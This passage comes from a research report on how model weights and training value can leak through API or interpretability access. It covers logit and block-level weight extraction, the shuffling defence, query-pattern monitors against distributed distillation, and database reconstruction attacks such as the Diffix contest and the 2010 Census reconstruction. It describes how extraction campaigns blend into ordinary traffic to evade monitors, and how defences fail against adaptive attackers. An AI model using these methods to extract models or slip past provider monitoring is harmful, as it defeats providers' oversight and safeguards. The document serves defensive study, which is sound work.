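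After these disclosures, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested refusing requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. They also considered limiting how many logits a user could collect for each prompt. But a limit based on the model's width would reveal the width, just as an auditor's refusals can reveal a database record. The provider would also have to pool all users' query records, because one person could open several accounts.

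Removing log probabilities does not prevent logit extraction if users can still adjust token scores. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits from the chosen token alone, using 3.7 queries per logit instead of the 0.25 needed with log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues add that fewer requests are needed once someone has found the space in which all the outputs lie. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and an API that returns log probabilities, a full list of logits would then take about 800 requests instead of 25,000. Whoever finds the space can publish it, so one user's queries can make other people's later queries more revealing. Today's interfaces often return less than either attack needs, and those of the Claude and GPT-5 families return no probabilities.

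Finlayson and colleagues argued against such restrictions, because the same leak lets customers check whether a provider has changed its model. If a model's logits change but the space they lie in does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. They thought this accountability mattered more than keeping a model's width secret, since knowing the width does not let a competitor recover the whole model.

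Probabilities can also leak facts about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained probes to predict attributes of an input that the user's question had not asked about. The probes did better than chance with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 training examples. The study also compared the top two logits at every layer, which a logit lens could provide, with an equal number of logits from the final layer alone. The two sets contained very similar information, although activations from the best layer contained more. For this kind of secret, a provider that returned a long list of final logits would already have revealed most of what its intermediate logits could reveal.

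### A complete transformer block

An attacker who can choose a transformer block's input vectors and read its output vector can recover far more than the output layer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on blocks that combined attention, a feed-forward part, normalisation and residual connections, where each query returned only the output vector for the last token. Their attack first recovers the combined effect of all the attention heads, then the feed-forward part, and then each head separately.

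The largest block had a width of 256, eight attention heads and 1,049,088 weights. Extracting it took 268,088 queries in most number formats, or about one for every four weights. The attack can use fewer queries than there are weights because each answer contains 256 numbers. Together the answers contained about 69 million numbers, 65 times the number of weights. A data cap equal to the block's size would have stopped this attack long before it finished, though it might not stop a more efficient one.

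Rounding did little to prevent extraction. Zheng and colleagues ran their targets in 64-bit, 32-bit and two 16-bit formats, and all 72 runs succeeded. In the coarsest format, bfloat16, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.82%. Production models often run in 16-bit formats, so a provider cannot rely on ordinary rounding to hide a block's weights from someone with this kind of access.

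These blocks were in some ways easier targets than real ones, because their weights were random, not trained, and they had no positional encoding, the component that represents token order. Zheng and colleagues also describe a concurrent attack by Xiaoen Lin and colleagues that handles several layers and one common type of positional encoding. That attack worked on small synthetic models, used the final vectors for every token, and relied on 128-bit arithmetic.

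### Feed-forward blocks in isolation

Other researchers attacked trained weights by sending inputs directly to a feed-forward block. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) had already extended extraction from ReLUs to smooth units, whose output changes gradually, with no abrupt switch for an attacker to find. A smooth unit's output curves along the direction of its weights, so measuring the whole block's curvature in enough ways can reveal the directions of its units' weights.

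In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) applied this idea to transformers that classify small photographs. With one set of 8,193 queries, they recovered the first-layer directions with an average alignment of 0.92 or 0.94 (1 is a perfect match), depending on the type of unit. They then held these directions fixed and used further queries to fit the block's remaining weights. When the copied block replaced the original, the classifier gave the same answer as before on over 92% of images.

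Rounding the outputs or adding noise greatly reduced recovery at first. When Hasan and Vassilev changed the spacing between their inputs, the average alignment rose again to about 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise. The spacing works like the scaling of inputs in the linear-layer example. A defence that withstands one fixed attack may therefore fail against an attacker who adjusts to it.

The number of queries in this method grows with the square of the block's input width. The 8,193 queries were for a width of 64, and the same measurements at a width of 8,192 would take about 134 million. Using gradients would take far fewer queries, because each gradient returns a whole row of slopes. At a width of 64, comparing 128 gradients would give the full curvature of one output. This comparison is based on arithmetic, not an experiment.

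Many current language models use gated feed-forward blocks, in which each unit multiplies two learned sums together. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, extracted such blocks from open models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The Qwen tests covered six layers, with all 1,024 inputs but only 128 of the outputs. For Llama, they recovered the directions of all 8,192 gates on a problem reduced to 256 inputs. The Gemma test covered all 1,152 inputs and outputs of one block.

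In high-precision arithmetic, the median error of the copies was below 1% in every case, and below 0.001% for the Qwen layers. In lower-precision formats, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and none of these copies reproduced every stored weight.

Shi and Fu say that their experiments are not an attack on a model's API, because nobody knows how to obtain a block's own outputs from the model's final outputs. Interpretability queries could provide those block outputs. A researcher who can patch any vector into the input of a feed-forward block and read the block's output has exactly the access that both studies assumed. A provider could withhold this access by allowing patches only of activations that the model produced on real text, or by returning only the effect on the final answer.

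### Shuffled activations

The experiment closest to reading a model's activations comes from secure inference, which runs a model while keeping the weights hidden from the client and the client's input hidden from the server. Computing on encrypted numbers is slow, and the non-linear steps account for 75% to 90% of the delay, so some systems let the client do those steps unencrypted. The client then has the inputs X and outputs Y of the linear layers and could solve for the weights with W = YX⁻¹.

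To prevent this, the server shuffles the numbers in each activation vector into a new random order before sending them. Even 100 numbers have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, but shuffling does not change the numbers themselves. Suppose two nearly identical activations arrive as (0.31, −1.20, 0.85) and (0.86, 0.30, −1.21). Matching each number to the closest one in the other vector puts the second into the same order as the first: (0.30, −1.21, 0.86).

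Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, used this matching to attack two small open language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. The client never learns the true order of the numbers, but it only needs a consistent one. Solving the equations then gives the weight matrices with rows and columns rearranged, and these matrices do the same calculation as the originals. The queries cost about one dollar, and the recovered weights differed from the true ones by between 0.0001 and 0.01 on the study's measure.

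The attack needs activations that differ slightly, which is difficult with text because changing even one token usually changes the activations a lot. Li and colleagues got the small differences from random errors that the secure calculation introduces when it shortens numbers. These errors gave the attacker new equations, although such noise might have protected the weights. They also report that limiting the number of queries, an earlier defence, had proved insufficient.

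Disguising activations in a similar way, by shuffling their order, would hide which number was which but not what the layer calculates. An access provider might consider it because a probe can work on shuffled activations. But the probe would need the order to stay the same from one query to the next, and in that case an attacker would not even need to do the matching.

### Gradients and hidden activations

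The extraction in *Extraction meets Distillation* is meant for an attacker who sees only labels, but several of its stages relied on internal access:

| Stage | Additional information used |
|---|---|
| Finding where the label boundary bends | Exact gradients and differences between logits |
| Grouping the bends by hidden unit | True hidden activations |
| Recovering deeper layers | True weights of earlier layers |
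| Correcting the size of the recovered weights | True weights of the target |

An attacker who had accurately recovered the earlier layers could use them to recover the deeper ones, although interpretability queries would not supply the true weights directly.

Even with this help, the results varied widely. On the two smallest synthetic networks, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of test inputs. On two classifiers of small photographs, agreement was only 56% and 58%, though both copies did better than ordinary distillation on three measures of similarity. Without using the true weights, the researchers recovered the signs less accurately, but the finished copy still agreed closely with the original. An auditor who measured only agreement could therefore mistake a good imitation of the model for recovery of its weights.

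### Distance from a frontier model

In 2025, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* called complete parameter recovery impractical for models with billions of weights, and none of these experiments comes near that size. A model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers would have roughly 875 million weights per layer, over 800 times as many as the largest block that Zheng and colleagues extracted.

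In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed why earlier attacks on small networks did not work on production language models. Production models are far larger, accept only tokens as input, use units other than ReLUs, contain attention and normalisation, and return answers of limited precision. The 2026 experiments dealt with the units, the attention, the normalisation and some of the loss of precision, but only for parts of models or for small models.

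Interpretability access could remove the restriction to tokens and make depth less of an obstacle. An attacker who can read activations throughout the model can treat each layer as a separate problem, instead of having to work through every layer at once from the final output. In Li and colleagues' attack, the client received activations from all the linear layers in the same run. The number of vectors such an attack needs depends mainly on the width of the layers, so doubling the number of layers would not necessarily double the number of queries.

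An ordinary interpretability interface would usually reveal less than this. It might return the residual stream at a few layers, the strongest features in a sparse autoencoder, or a single score for each patch. Researchers also mostly use natural text, whose activations may cover only some of the directions an attacker needs. How much protection these limits give is unknown, because every experiment here used queries designed for extraction rather than a realistic sequence of research queries.

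Researchers could measure cumulative leakage from interpretability queries without access to a closed model. They could take the complete query log of a finished interpretability study on an open model, give it to a team that has not seen the weights, and compare the weights the team recovers with the real ones. They could then repeat the test and also provide a related open model, such as a published ancestor, to see how much it helps. The test would cover only the attacks the team knew how to carry out.

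## Tests of detectors that watch query patterns

A provider can also look for extraction without working out what its answers reveal. A query-pattern monitor compares the history of users' queries with a record of ordinary use and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. It needs no equations for the model, so a provider can use it against distillation, where the answers need not determine any particular secret. Its alarms are weaker evidence than an audit of the answers, which can show that a log discloses a weight, whoever sent the queries. The monitor detects only unusual queries, so it may flag honest users and miss a thief whose queries look normal.

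### Complete and sound defences

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studied defences that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a user's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest users can interact with the model freely, and sound if it catches dishonest users and prevents them from reverse engineering the model. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, completeness by answering every query and soundness by refusing every query.

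A defence with both properties would give provable security if the model were hard to learn from the answers honest users receive. A thief would have to behave like an honest user to avoid being caught, and would then learn too little to copy the model. If the model were easy to learn from those answers, the thief could copy it with honest-looking queries, and no monitor would help.

Karchmer's main theorem concerns models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of simple questions about it. Karchmer proves that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient defence for these models can be sound and also meet even a basic form of completeness.

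The assumption is that a puzzle called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. Someone secretly picks some of the positions in a string of bits. A solver receives many random strings, each labeled odd or even for the number of 1s in the picked positions. If all the labels are right, the solver can find the positions by elimination, much as Audit Expert reduces its matrix, but nobody knows a fast method when some of the labels are wrong.

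The proof uses covert learning, a theory of how to learn from queries while someone else watches. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory's standard of secrecy. An efficient observer who sees every query and answer learns no more than random examples would have revealed, so a monitor that inspects such queries has nothing to detect.

The theorem rules out a guarantee against every efficient attacker. It doesn't show how often a monitor will miss the attackers a company actually faces, and it isn't specific to language models. Anand and colleagues also report that covert learning has produced few new algorithms, perhaps because it depends on hardness assumptions and a demanding definition.

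Lowering a monitor's detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on detection rates for monitors that flag queries too similar to earlier ones, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They studied attackers searching for inputs that a model would misclassify, not attackers trying to copy the model. How well a monitor can detect extraction under this trade-off depends on what ordinary traffic looks like.

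### One million chat turns

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests query monitoring on real conversations. In its scenario, an attacker spreads a distillation campaign over many accounts, as in campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026. The provider cannot link the accounts through payment or network details, so it must rely on the queries alone.

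The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each scrambled internet address as an account and developed the monitor on about one million user turns from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks. After fixing every design choice, Khilar ran the monitor once on 17 later, held-out weeks. The campaigns were artificial, each with 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or around 33 per account, which matched the volume of a typical ordinary account.

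The monitor converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its topic, then combines these lists into a profile of the account. It adjusts the profile for what was normal over the previous four weeks, so that a popular topic doesn't count as unusual. It then looks for a group of accounts whose profiles differ from normal in the same direction and scores how concentrated the group's topics are. Khilar used the scores of the most unusual groups in past weeks to set a threshold at which about 1% of weeks without a campaign should cause an alarm, and counted a detection only if the alarm disappeared when the campaign was removed.

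The study compared three ways of choosing the suspicious group. The two-scale test gives more weight to accounts that differ strongly from normal. Hollowed selection ignores the strength of the difference and compares only its direction. Multi-outlier selection examines up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score. On the untouched weeks, they gave these results:

| | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
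|---|---|---|---|
| Naive campaign of maths questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, blended with ordinary traffic | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be hardest to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

On the development weeks, monitors that judge accounts one at a time caught the maths campaign at most 1% of the time, while the two-scale test caught it 93% of the time. No single account was doing anything unusual, so the campaign could be detected only by looking at activity across accounts.

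Blending campaigns into ordinary traffic lowered every method's detection rate, though hollowed selection still detected about half of the blended campaigns. It detected 96% of them when run on all accounts active in a week instead of a smaller sample. Some campaigns were hard to detect even without blending. On the development weeks, the two-scale test detected 62% of campaigns built from coding tasks but only 1% of those built from a broad mixture of instructions.

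An alarm also identifies only some of the colluding accounts. When the two-scale test raised an alarm on the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12–31% of all colluders, so a reviewer would still have to find the rest.

### The benign-coordination barrier

Ordinary users often act alike without planning to. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts may send similar requests from several accounts. Khilar calls this obstacle the benign-coordination barrier. A monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the barrier is the score that the highest-scoring group of ordinary users stays below in 99% of weeks.

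Suppose this top group usually scores between 1 and 2, but a homework deadline produces a score of 5 in one week out of 50. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the provider must set the threshold above 5. A campaign that scores 4 will then go undetected every week, even though in 98% of weeks it is more distinctive than any group of ordinary users.

The barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign, but it can change over time. Khilar compared how strongly accounts moved together in real weeks with the same measure after their queries were shuffled. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the untouched weeks, so a provider that measured its traffic only once would have had an outdated figure within months.

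The law-matching result describes the worst case, in which some honest users behave exactly like the campaign. If such a group appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, independently of other traffic, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most α can detect the campaign with probability at most

α / π

For example, suppose the matching group appears in 20% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. The queries in a week with the campaign look the same as those in a week with the honest group, so the monitor must raise an alarm equally often in both. If it did so more than 5% of the time, the honest group alone would push false alarms above 1%. The monitor can therefore catch the campaign at most 5% of the time, whatever algorithm it uses.

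If a thief's queries differ slightly from ordinary ones, the provider can accumulate evidence over several weeks. The best test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where α is the false-alarm rate and D measures how much evidence one week provides. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that is 4.6 weeks if D is 1 and 46 weeks if D is 0.1. Blending in with ordinary queries can therefore delay detection but not prevent it, though the thief may have collected enough answers by then.

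Khilar also calculated how many extra useful queries a campaign could hide. About 1.5% of ordinary queries in the data were on the maths topics the thief wanted. At that rate, the 19,680 queries that a campaign would send in twelve weeks would include roughly 290 on those topics. The campaign could hide only about 51 more from an ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch. The number of extra queries it could hide grows with the square root of the total, so a campaign four times as large could hide only twice as many. Real monitors do not know which accounts to watch, so a provider could not rely on this figure as a limit on leakage.

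### When colluders are rare

The 50 colluders made up 14–50% of the accounts in the weeks where Khilar inserted them. In a service with 100,000 active accounts, they would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, no detector in the study combined a low false-alarm rate with useful detection, so a provider could not deploy any of them.

The main problem was finding the right accounts. With 50 colluders among 10,000 accounts, the two-scale test caught none of the campaigns, but when Khilar gave it the true list of colluders, their score was above the threshold. Multi-outlier selection found the naive campaigns in 93–100% of tests on populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but only with a threshold chosen using the test data. With thresholds based on past data, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%. These populations combined accounts from different weeks, which probably made detection easier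 by breaking up groups of ordinary users who were active together.

A thief who evades a monitor may have to give up useful queries to do so. Khilar trained small models on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected. One model, which initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems, gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 queries in a detectable campaign. No campaign that evaded every detector gave it more than 4.4 points. But that result comes from one small model, two training runs and a test of 400 problems. Another model, which already had some of the skill, gained 9.8 points from only 100 queries, and evading detection did not measurably reduce its gain.

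The monitor also responds to unusual topics rather than to extraction itself. When Khilar simulated honest customers running a maths benchmark from three or ten accounts, they triggered the two-scale test in 79–80% of the development weeks, as often as distillation did. Runs of a broader benchmark triggered it in only 2–7% of those weeks.

A provider could investigate an alarm by slowing down the flagged accounts at random times and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work to colluders the monitor had not flagged. It also gave false positives for 82–98% of honest teams that shared a queue of work and switched accounts when one slowed down. The test would take twelve weeks, and honest customers would get worse service throughout.

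The study has a single author, and its data come from consumer chat, where one internet address may represent several people. Companies that use an API may behave differently, and only a provider can measure how its own customers do. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all the results, including those for the 74 that failed, which makes the negative findings easier to trust.

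### Detection across different attacks

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark comparing six extraction attacks and ten defences. It tested three older query-pattern monitors against attacks they had not been designed for. MMD, the method from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector*, compares the overall distribution of a batch of queries with that of ordinary traffic. PRADA examines the distances between queries, and SEAT looks for unusually similar pairs.

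The monitors judged batches of 50 queries from two attacks. One attack drew on a fixed pool of mostly ordinary chat requests. The other generated its own queries from templates and follow-up questions.

| Monitor | Fixed-pool batches caught | Generated batches caught | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

Each attack supplied only 20 batches, so 5% is one batch. The false-alarm rates are even less certain because they come from only four ordinary batches. One false alarm gives a rate of 25%, and a monitor with none could still have a true rate of up to 53% at the 95% confidence level. But the difference between 0% and 100% detection is too large to be due to chance. MMD and SEAT detected one way of generating queries, so a provider that tested them only on that attack would have greatly overestimated its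 protection.

Failing to detect the fixed-pool attack could be harmful because that attack sometimes produced the better copy. With one pair of models, its copy averaged 61.1% on six standard tests, compared with 59.1% for the copy made using generated queries. With another pair, the fixed-pool copy averaged 57.6% and the generated-query copy 63.3%.

Other types of defence were inconsistent too. One method alters the model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. It reduced the copy's accuracy by 3.5 points for the generated-query attack and 0.8 points for the fixed-pool attack, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points for a third attack. Another method is meant to identify a copy after it has been made, based on how often its answers to test questions match the original's. Liu and colleagues paired each of three copies with each of four models that were not copies. The copy scored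 higher in only two of the twelve pairs, whereas guessing would have got about six right.

### Monitoring interpretability queries

None of these experiments used interpretability queries, so any conclusions about such queries are inferences. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that monitors which build a history for each user rely on the provider being able to link queries to identifiable people who collaborate little or not at all. A provider that gives internal access to a few dozen named research groups can come much closer to meeting that condition than one with 100,000 anonymous accounts, and can examine each group's full history and ask about anything odd. Partial knowledge of who works together may also help. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor recovered 96–100% of them, although it used a threshold and a campaign size that a real provider would not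 know.

A small pool also gives the provider little history for setting a threshold. After a year, the provider would have 52 weekly scores. If it set the threshold at the highest score, it should still expect a false alarm in about one week in 53, or 1.9%, even if research habits stayed the same. Those habits would probably change, because each new project could bring a new pattern of queries.

Honest research may also look much more like extraction than ordinary chat does. The Space Needle experiment's sweep of layers and positions takes 400 almost identical queries. A monitor designed to detect systematic coverage would flag this, as Khilar's monitor flagged benchmark runs. Suppose a group runs a full sweep in half of weeks, and a thief's queries look exactly like such a sweep. By the law-matching result, a monitor limited to false alarms in 1% of weeks could detect the thief at most 2%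 of the time. If the provider investigated false alarms in a quarter of weeks, the limit would rise to 50%. Investigating that many may be practical with a few dozen known groups, especially if each has described its planned experiments in advance. The reviewer could then check whether the queries match the plan, though a thief could also submit a plausible plan.

The pattern of queries also doesn't reliably show how much data the provider returns. The 400 patched runs together return far less data than a single prompt recorded at every layer. A monitor that looks for long, repetitive sequences would flag the patching and probably miss the recording. To catch the recording, it would have to log the text of the prompts, which internal values each query requests, and how many numbers the provider returns.

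Even a perfect query monitor could not protect a linear layer if researchers may read its exact inputs and outputs and ordinary text produces enough independent activations to solve for its weights. A thief could recover the weights using only ordinary queries, so the defence cannot be both complete and sound. This follows from linear algebra and requires no cryptographic assumption. To protect the weights, the provider would have to return less information to all researchers, including honest ones.

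## Field tests of protected statistical databases

Statistical agencies and software companies already limit what every user receives. Researchers have tested several of their systems by trying to recover the protected data. No interpretability service has a comparable test record, so all the evidence in this section comes from databases.

### Diffix

Diffix is a commercial system that stands between an analyst and a confidential database. The analyst may ask any number of counting questions, and Diffix adds random noise to each answer. Each extra condition in a question adds another layer of noise with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst can't average out the noise by repeating a question, because Diffix adds the same noise every time. It also hides small counts and forbids many SQL operations, including "or". Aircloak, the company that sold Diffix, advertised it as compliant with European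 privacy law.

From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) describe attacking a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' ID numbers and wanted to learn whose loans had a particular status.

The Dinur–Nissim attack needs counts for random groups of people. Cohen and Nissim picked the groups using arithmetic that Diffix still allowed, because listing the clients in each group would have required many conditions and brought heavy noise. They multiplied each client's ID number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and used one digit of the answer to decide whether the client was in the group. The digits were close enough to random, and the question stayed short. With 25 primes, 14 powers, five digit positions and two rules for reading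 the digit, they had 3,500 different questions.

The noise in each answer had a standard deviation of 4. Cohen and Nissim used linear programming to find the values that best fitted all 3,500 answers. They did this for four ranges of ID numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, and recovered every loan's status. The square roots of these sizes are between 8.5 and 12, so the noise was well below the level at which the theorem stops guaranteeing success.

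A little more noise would not have helped much. In simulations with 100 records and 2,550 questions, the attack's average accuracy was still about 95% when the noise's standard deviation rose to 7. An attacker also did not necessarily need to know the ID numbers beforehand. In another simulation, an attack using 3,500 questions identified 11 of the 12 ID numbers present in a range of 100, with no false positives.

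Aircloak confirmed that the attack had achieved the best possible score under the contest's rules. It said only two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both weaknesses. Cohen and Nissim had not examined the fixes when they published. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version of Diffix, still lists a form of the attack. This form works only if the data includes a text column of largely random identifiers and the attacker already knows all of them.

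### TableBuilder

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) lets people make their own tables from census data with its online tool TableBuilder. The tool's algorithm adds a random whole number from a fixed range, such as −2 to 2, to each count and hides very small counts. If two questions cover exactly the same people, it adds the same noise to both answers, so rephrasing a question reveals nothing new.

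Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found a way to get fresh noise without changing the true answer. For example, an attacker who wants the exact population of a suburb can ask for the number of people under 40 and the number aged 40 or over, and add the two replies. The attacker can then divide the same people differently, such as into those aged 20 to 59 and everyone else. The new groups get new noise, but their true counts add up to the same total.

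Eleven age categories can be split into two groups in 1,023 ways, and the true counts of the two groups always add up to the same total. With noise between −2 and 2 on each count, one such sum is typically off by about 2. The average of 200 sums is typically off by 0.14, so rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the right total more than 99.9% of the time. To recover a small or hidden count, the attacker finds the total for several common categories, finds it again with the rare category included, and subtracts.

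For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar ran the attack on the ABS's algorithm with other data, not on the live census tool. The attack recovers counts, not individual records. On an artificial dataset with 107 categories and noise of up to 2 either way, it recovered 104 of the 107 counts with 100 queries per category. With 400 queries per category, it recovered all of them, including six that the algorithm had hidden. On an extract from US census data, with noise of up to 5 either way, it correctly recovered 63% of the counts of people by age with 100 queries per age, and 93% with 500.

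Keeping the size of the noise secret offered little protection. An attacker can ask for the number of men, the number of women and the total, then compare the sum of the first two with the third. If the noise is at most 5, they can differ by up to 15. By repeating this for other groups, Asghar and Kaafar could determine that the limit was 5 with 200 queries more than 95% of the time.

The rule about identical groups can itself leak information. Suppose an analyst knows that 30 of the 31 people in a group are married and wants to know about the last one. They ask for the size of the group and the number of married people in it. If everyone is married, both questions cover the same people and the replies must match, so different replies prove that the last person is unmarried. Asghar and Kaafar credit this attack to earlier work.

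The ABS acknowledged the problem and told Asghar and Kaafar that it planned to limit each user's queries, give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data, and monitor usage logs. They thought tighter access was an improvement but doubted that the ABS could choose a safe limit or recognise an attack, since an attacker could mix the attack queries with innocent ones. They calculated that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries, as it does under advanced composition. With noise of up to 2, even a limit of 100 queries per count would have been too high.

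TableBuilder resisted the attack that defeated Diffix because its menus give no obvious way to select random groups of people. Diffix resisted the attack that defeated TableBuilder because it attaches some of its noise to each condition in a query, and that noise remains when an attacker averages over many ways of splitting a group.

### Reconstructing the 2010 Census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 count of 308.7 million people. Many of these statistics described single census blocks, some of which had only one resident. To protect privacy, the Bureau swapped some households' records between locations before publishing. It kept the swapped file confidential and released individual records only for a 10% sample, with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. But it published counts from the same file for every block, because it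 considered totals safer than individual records.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption while working for the Bureau, in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For a South Dakota block with one resident, they could do this by hand. One table showed that the resident was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. For larger blocks, software searched for a set of records that fitted every table.

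More than one set of records may fit the published tables, so the researchers also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. In 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible when ages were sorted into 38 groups. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the records could differ between solutions. Anyone can do this calculation from those tables, so an attacker would know which blocks they had reconstructed exactly.

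The calculation also shows how leakage accumulates. With 32 sets of tables, the researchers could be certain about 82.9 million people. Two more sets, which gave extra detail about race, raised this to 97.2 million.

Even an exact reconstruction reproduces only the swapped file, which differs from people's original responses to the Bureau. Compared with those responses, 91.9% of all reconstructed records were correct with grouped ages and 46.6% with exact ages.

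The reconstructed records had no names. To add them, the researchers looked for people of the same sex and age in the same block in a second database, which did contain names. They then checked whether the race and ethnicity in the reconstructed record matched that person's census response. They tried this with two databases:

- With commercial data bought around 2010, they matched 166.1 million people to a record and confirmed 68.5 million of the matches, or 41.2%.
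- With accurate names, locations, sexes and ages taken from the census itself, they matched 267.8 million and confirmed 208.5 million, or 77.9%.

The commercial data were often wrong or out of date. Even matching them to the original census records would have produced only 49.4% correct results.

### How much was chance

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) responded to earlier results from this project by simulating random guessing, and concluded that most of the reported matches would have occurred by chance. They compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) pointed out that someone could guess that each person belongs to the majority race in their block. Francis did not consider this an attack,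 because census tables are meant to support that kind of inference.

Abowd and colleagues later added such guesses to their experiment. The last column of this table uses the accurate database and covers the people they considered most vulnerable.

| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Correct, commercial data | Correct, accurate data | Correct, most vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|---|
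| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| The most common combination in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| A random guess in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The critics were right about the overall totals. With commercial data, guessing the most common combination was correct for 76.3 million people, 7.8 million more than the reconstruction was. The totals therefore do not measure how many people the tables exposed.

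Abowd and colleagues answer that a guess based on someone's neighbours would be just as accurate if that person had never filled in a census form. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of people identified as white, anyone can guess a resident's race with high confidence. An inference is a disclosure only when it depends on the person's own response.

To isolate such cases, they looked at blocks with only one possible solution. In those blocks, they picked out people whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common combination and who were the only resident of their sex and age group. The accurate database contained about 3.4 million such people. The attack matched 2.4 million of them to a record, and 95.2% of those matches were correct. Guessing from the neighbours was nearly always wrong, because these people differed from them.

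Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. An enormous number of reconstructions fit the tables, and each could attach different identities to the records, so one successful reconstruction proves little. This is a good objection where exact ages matter, because the block tables leave many of them undetermined, but it fails for the 97 million people in blocks with only one solution by age group. Ruggles has also argued that an investigator would give up after realising that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. Most reconstructed records with exact ages are wrong, but an attacker can use age groups instead and calculate which blocks to trust.

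The experiment therefore confirmed disclosures for about 2.3 million people, less than 1% of the population, rather than for the 208.5 million in the overall total. The 2.3 million figure is a lower limit because the researchers used fewer than a fifth of the sets of tables. They suggest that other tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as whether someone was in a same-sex marriage, but did not test this.

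### Noise in the 2020 Census

For the 2020 Census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues compared it with the alternatives by applying each method to the 2010 data and repeating the attack. The middle columns show how many reconstructed records agreed with the original responses when ages were grouped.

| Protection | All blocks | Blocks of 1–9 people | Blocks of 1,000 or more | Correct inferences about the most vulnerable |
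|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 74.0% | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1% | 94.9% | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6% | 53.0% | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 21.8% |

With the 2020 system, an attacker did little better on the most vulnerable people than someone guessing in proportion to the block's population. Swapping half of all homes protected these people much less well and made most published statistics less accurate than the 2020 system did.

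The noise reduced accuracy mainly in small places. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 8% of the records agreed with the original responses. The noise is meant to cause some disagreement, but this also makes the details published for any one small block unreliable. The errors matter less when many blocks are combined, and Abowd and colleagues report that the data remained accurate enough for drawing electoral districts.

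The Bureau had to decide how much accuracy to give up. It adjusted the system extensively to improve accuracy and set a total ε of 19.61 for the tables used in redistricting. Leaving aside the small allowance δ, that lets one person's response change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 330 million. This is the worst case for all the tables together, and each statistic used only part of the total ε. Still, a bound this loose guarantees very little by itself. The evidence that the 2020 system protects people comes mostly from the simulated attacks, which cover only the methods the researchers tried.

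### The ban on noise

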